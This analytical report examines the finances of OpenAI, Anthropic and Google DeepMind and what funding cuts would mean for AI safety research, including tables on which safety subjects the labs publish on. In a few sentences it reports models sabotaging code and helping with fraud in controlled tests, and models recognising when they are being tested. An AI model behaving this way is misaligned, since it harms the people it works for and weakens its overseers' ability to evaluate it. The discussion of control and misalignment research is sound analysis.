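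The $45 billion is from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the figure, and that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 have been poor. Its forecast of that year's cash burn was about $8 billion in early 2025, $17 billion later in 2025 and $25 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

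OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. To burn $45 billion in 2026, it would have to average almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. It had $73 billion at the end of March, so it would have about $32 billion left at the end of the year and would run out in autumn 2027 (our arithmetic). Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI could use up the $122 billion it raised in March in 2028. The dates may differ because investors had not paid in all of that money by the end of the quarter, or because the later date assumes lower spending. Either way, OpenAI needs new investors fairly soon, and The Paypers reports that it is seeking them at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

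Anthropic has much more time. Its listing in November raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares to companies such as Google and Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. About $2 billion of that went to the founders for shares they sold. Adding the rest to the $131 billion Anthropic already had gives about $236 billion before fees (our arithmetic).

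But Anthropic has also committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due. If its revenue stopped growing, it would have to pay its staff from savings. It could do so for years, but not if it also kept signing contracts on this scale.

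Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's profits, so its safety team's funding depends on whether Alphabet's managers want to keep paying. Alphabet is still somewhat exposed to trouble at the other labs because Google owns part of Anthropic. Asianet Newsable puts the stake at 13.7%, worth about $147 billion at the offer price.

A fall in investors' enthusiasm for AI could therefore hurt all three labs at once. Enthusiasm fell somewhat this autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, amid worries in the markets about how much AI companies and their suppliers were borrowing. The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and the day of Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic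 in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic still sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target range.

### What a 30% cut would do

The field's percentage loss is the percentage cut at the labs multiplied by the labs' share of researchers. If the labs have 15% of the researchers, a 30% cut removes 4.5% of the field (0.30 × 0.15), and if they have 41%, it removes 12.3%. The table's percentages differ slightly because they are calculated from the underlying headcounts rather than these rounded shares.

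| Who cuts 30% of safety staff | People lost | Field before the cut | Loss (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs, McAleese's count | 27 | 620 | 4.4% |
| All labs, Glass.ai's count | 112 | 903 | 12.4% |
| Anthropic only, McAleese's count | 12 | 620 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI only, McAleese's count | 4.5 | 620 | 0.7% |

We think 41% is too high, so we treat 12% as an upper estimate. The last row matters because OpenAI is the lab most likely to run short of money and, going by McAleese's list, it has few safety researchers to lose.

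Some of the people who lost their jobs would take safety jobs elsewhere. Outside groups could afford to hire all 112 at $600,000 each, which would total about $67 million a year, or 4% of expected outside spending in 2026 (our arithmetic). But those groups couldn't replace the researchers' access to unreleased models, so some of the work could be lost even if everyone stayed in the field.

A lab can also cut safety research without losing staff, by giving it less computing. If Anthropic reduced safety's share of its research computing by 30%, from 6% to 4.2%, its safety researchers would run fewer experiments.

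The field depends about as heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving, as on the labs. We estimated that it would spend about $676 million in 2026. We calculate that a 30% cut in its spending would remove 7% to 10% of all spending on AI safety, while a 30% cut in the labs' safety spending would remove 6% to 15%.

### Would safety staff go early?

One reason to expect labs to move staff off safety research is that it earns little directly. Anthropic told investors that the returns on it were unclear, while new models bring in customers and revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. A manager who needs people for the next release could easily take them from a safety project that might help in five years.

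Labs have also closed safety teams before, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. But OpenAI more than doubled its total staff in the year around that closure, so a shortage of money can't have been the main cause. The closure is better evidence that safety teams can shrink while a lab is doing well than that labs cut them first when money is short. Most of the shrinkage came from resignations, which make cuts easy for any company because it only has to leave the jobs unfilled.

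This argument applies to work that current products don't need, such as theory and research on problems that only much more capable models would have. It also applies to methods that are years from being usable, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges.

The main counterargument is that dropping safety work could cost a lab far more than it saved. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express. That is about $8.3 billion over nine months, or an average of $2.2 billion a year from each. We estimated that Anthropic spends $350 million to $990 million a year on safety research, so losing one such customer after an accident would cost it more in revenue than its whole safety budget. Cutting that budget by 30% would save at most $300 million, or 0.4% of the computing payments due in the next year (our arithmetic).

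Public worry about AI can also affect a lab's access to investors. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, citing growing concern about the risks of advanced AI. Some experts think the real reason was doubt about how the market would value a company with such large losses. If OpenAI's explanation is even partly true, it has a financial reason to keep employing people whose work makes its models look safe.

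Regulators also require some of the work. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models. President Biden's executive order on AI required labs to share test results with the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so this protection can disappear quickly. All three labs have also published rules that make developing or releasing a model depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. They wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them, though doing so during a round of cuts would attract attention.

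Incidents can also lead companies to move staff to security and similar work. Anthropic temporarily transferred 150 engineers in a year with several incidents, but most of the teams were free to return to their usual work by early summer, so the transfer isn't evidence of a lasting shift.

Customers, laws, release rules and incidents all give labs reasons to keep funding roughly the same work, namely dangerous-capability tests, robustness, monitoring and security, but not much reason to fund theory. In its filing, Anthropic says of reliable, trustworthy and secure AI that "the market will reward it". That may well be right for those three qualities, but it is harder to see how customers would reward theoretical work such as proofs about AI systems that don't exist yet.

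#### Could shareholders force cuts?

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued in June that a listing would probably force Anthropic either to put shareholders ahead of its mission or to adopt a share structure that denied them control. Anthropic chose the share structure. One class of shares gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the board. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders have no say in how the company is run.

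That protects safety research from shareholders only if the founders want to protect it. Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock. We think this pressure is weak for now because the safety budget is small compared with the rest of Anthropic's spending.

Under Anthropic's strategy, its income matters more to its safety research than its shareholders do. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, reports that the company argues in the filing that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer. If the company is right, its safety research needs the models that revenue pays for, and a long fall in revenue would damage the research even if nobody on the safety team lost a job.

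### What the labs work on

*Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* is the most detailed attempt to sort the labs' safety papers by subject and explain why the labs choose those subjects. The IAPS team looked for papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the companies' websites, then searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

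The first version counted 61 papers. The team then found errors in the preprint search code, and the corrected version of 25 September 2024 counts 80.

They also asked what a company gains from each kind of research, considering its reputation, its dealings with regulators, and whether the work would make its models more useful. They left out lab leaders' values because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research and thought profit might matter more as the stakes rose. The last column summarises their answers.

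| Category | Papers | Main incentives for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful, with quick returns |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers and may lead to better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use where failures are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking in AI systems | 3 | Little yet, and some remedies would limit what agents can do |
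| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little for current products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and public image |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Little, with a risk of bad publicity |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Some, but it may be unclear who is to blame for a failure |
| Control | 0 | Could let a lab use models it doesn't fully trust |

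The first four categories have 69 of the 80 papers, or 86% (our arithmetic). The team expected the labs to keep working on all four. Model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design had few papers, and the team thought they probably wouldn't get many more. The labs had published nothing on control, but the team expected them to take it up if outside researchers showed it worked.

The three areas are neglected for different reasons. A lab that deliberately trains a deceptive model may frighten the public, encourage new regulation and create evidence that might be used in court to show it knew its products could be dangerous. Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when AI systems interact, and a company can more easily avoid blame for a failure that involves several firms' systems. Safety by design is the search for new kinds of AI that people could show to be safe from the start,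 for example by mathematical proof. It would take years and might require the labs to give up the methods their products rely on.

Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, concluded that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps.

#### The missing papers

Arthur Conmy found about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work missing from the data. In comments on Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, he listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broad definition, and two blog posts that he considered as good as an Anthropic update that was included.

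Oscar Delaney, the first author, replied that neither search had found most of those papers. He didn't want to add them by hand, because that would treat DeepMind differently from the other labs. He had included Anthropic's update because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

That rule is defensible for a count, but it makes comparisons between labs unreliable. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers (63%). Adding Conmy's five papers and two posts would lower that share to 46% and raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of all the labs' papers, still behind human feedback (our arithmetic). So the objection weakens the idea that interpretability is mainly an Anthropic project, but it doesn't change the order of the leading categories or affect the three neglected areas.

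#### Which research is concentrated in the labs?

The count covers only the labs. To see which subjects they dominate, we also need to know what everyone else is working on. The conference papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker give a rough comparison, though they cover 2019 to 2026 and include the labs' own work, and the tracker sorts them into different categories.

| Subject | Part of the labs' papers | Part of all conference safety papers | Ratio (our arithmetic) |
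|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, or alignment training | 39% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Robustness | 13% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% | 0.8 |

If the labs had authors on 10% of all safety papers, these ratios would put them on about 20% of alignment training papers and 8% of interpretability papers. Labs therefore seem to specialise in training models to behave well, which is also the safety work with the most obvious commercial value. Most papers on alignment training still come from outside the labs.

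One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post took the small number of lab papers as strong evidence that most safety research comes from outside the top labs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research didn't think counting papers was a good way to settle the question. He thought the amount of outside research was competitive with the labs', and that outsiders had probably made more progress on safety overall. Redwood is an outside group, so he may be inclined to rate outside work highly, but he also follows the labs' research closely.

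Tests of unreleased models are much more concentrated in the labs than any subject in the table, because outsiders can do them only if a lab gives them access. When money is short, a lab has good reasons to keep running these tests itself, but less reason to keep paying outsiders to test the models as well.

### The neglected areas since 2024

Control has changed the most. As of July 2024, the IAPS team could find no papers on it from the labs. By August 2026, Anthropic was using control daily to screen the actions of its own AI agents. As the team had predicted, a lab adopted the idea after outsiders developed it. The screening protects Anthropic's own systems, so we expect it would survive cuts better than most research.

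Work on model organisms has continued to appear on Anthropic's alignment site, as the team thought it might despite the poor incentives. Anthropic also has a new practical reason to do this work. Wang and Soni report that its filing describes models' awareness of being tested as "a significant limitation" on judging their safety. Running safety tests on a model organism is one way to check whether the tests still work.

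Fear of bad publicity seems to have been weaker than the team expected. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's own research had found models sabotaging code and helping with fraud in controlled tests, and the company went public anyway.

Google DeepMind now helps to fund multi-agent safety research through the call for proposals, though most of the money will presumably pay for work outside the company. The zero in the table understates DeepMind's earlier work on the subject. The IAPS team knew of relevant work, including a set of tests called Melting Pot for how well AI agents cooperate, but those papers didn't meet its criteria. The attack on Hugging Face, in which many agents took part, has also made it harder for labs to put off work on multi-agent safety.

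We have seen no similar change in safety by design. Agent foundations, one of its branches, had almost disappeared from conference papers by 2025. By 2024, Britain's ARIA had committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, the largest commitment to safety by design that we know of. A fall in the labs' income would do little direct harm to this research, since the labs pay for little of it.
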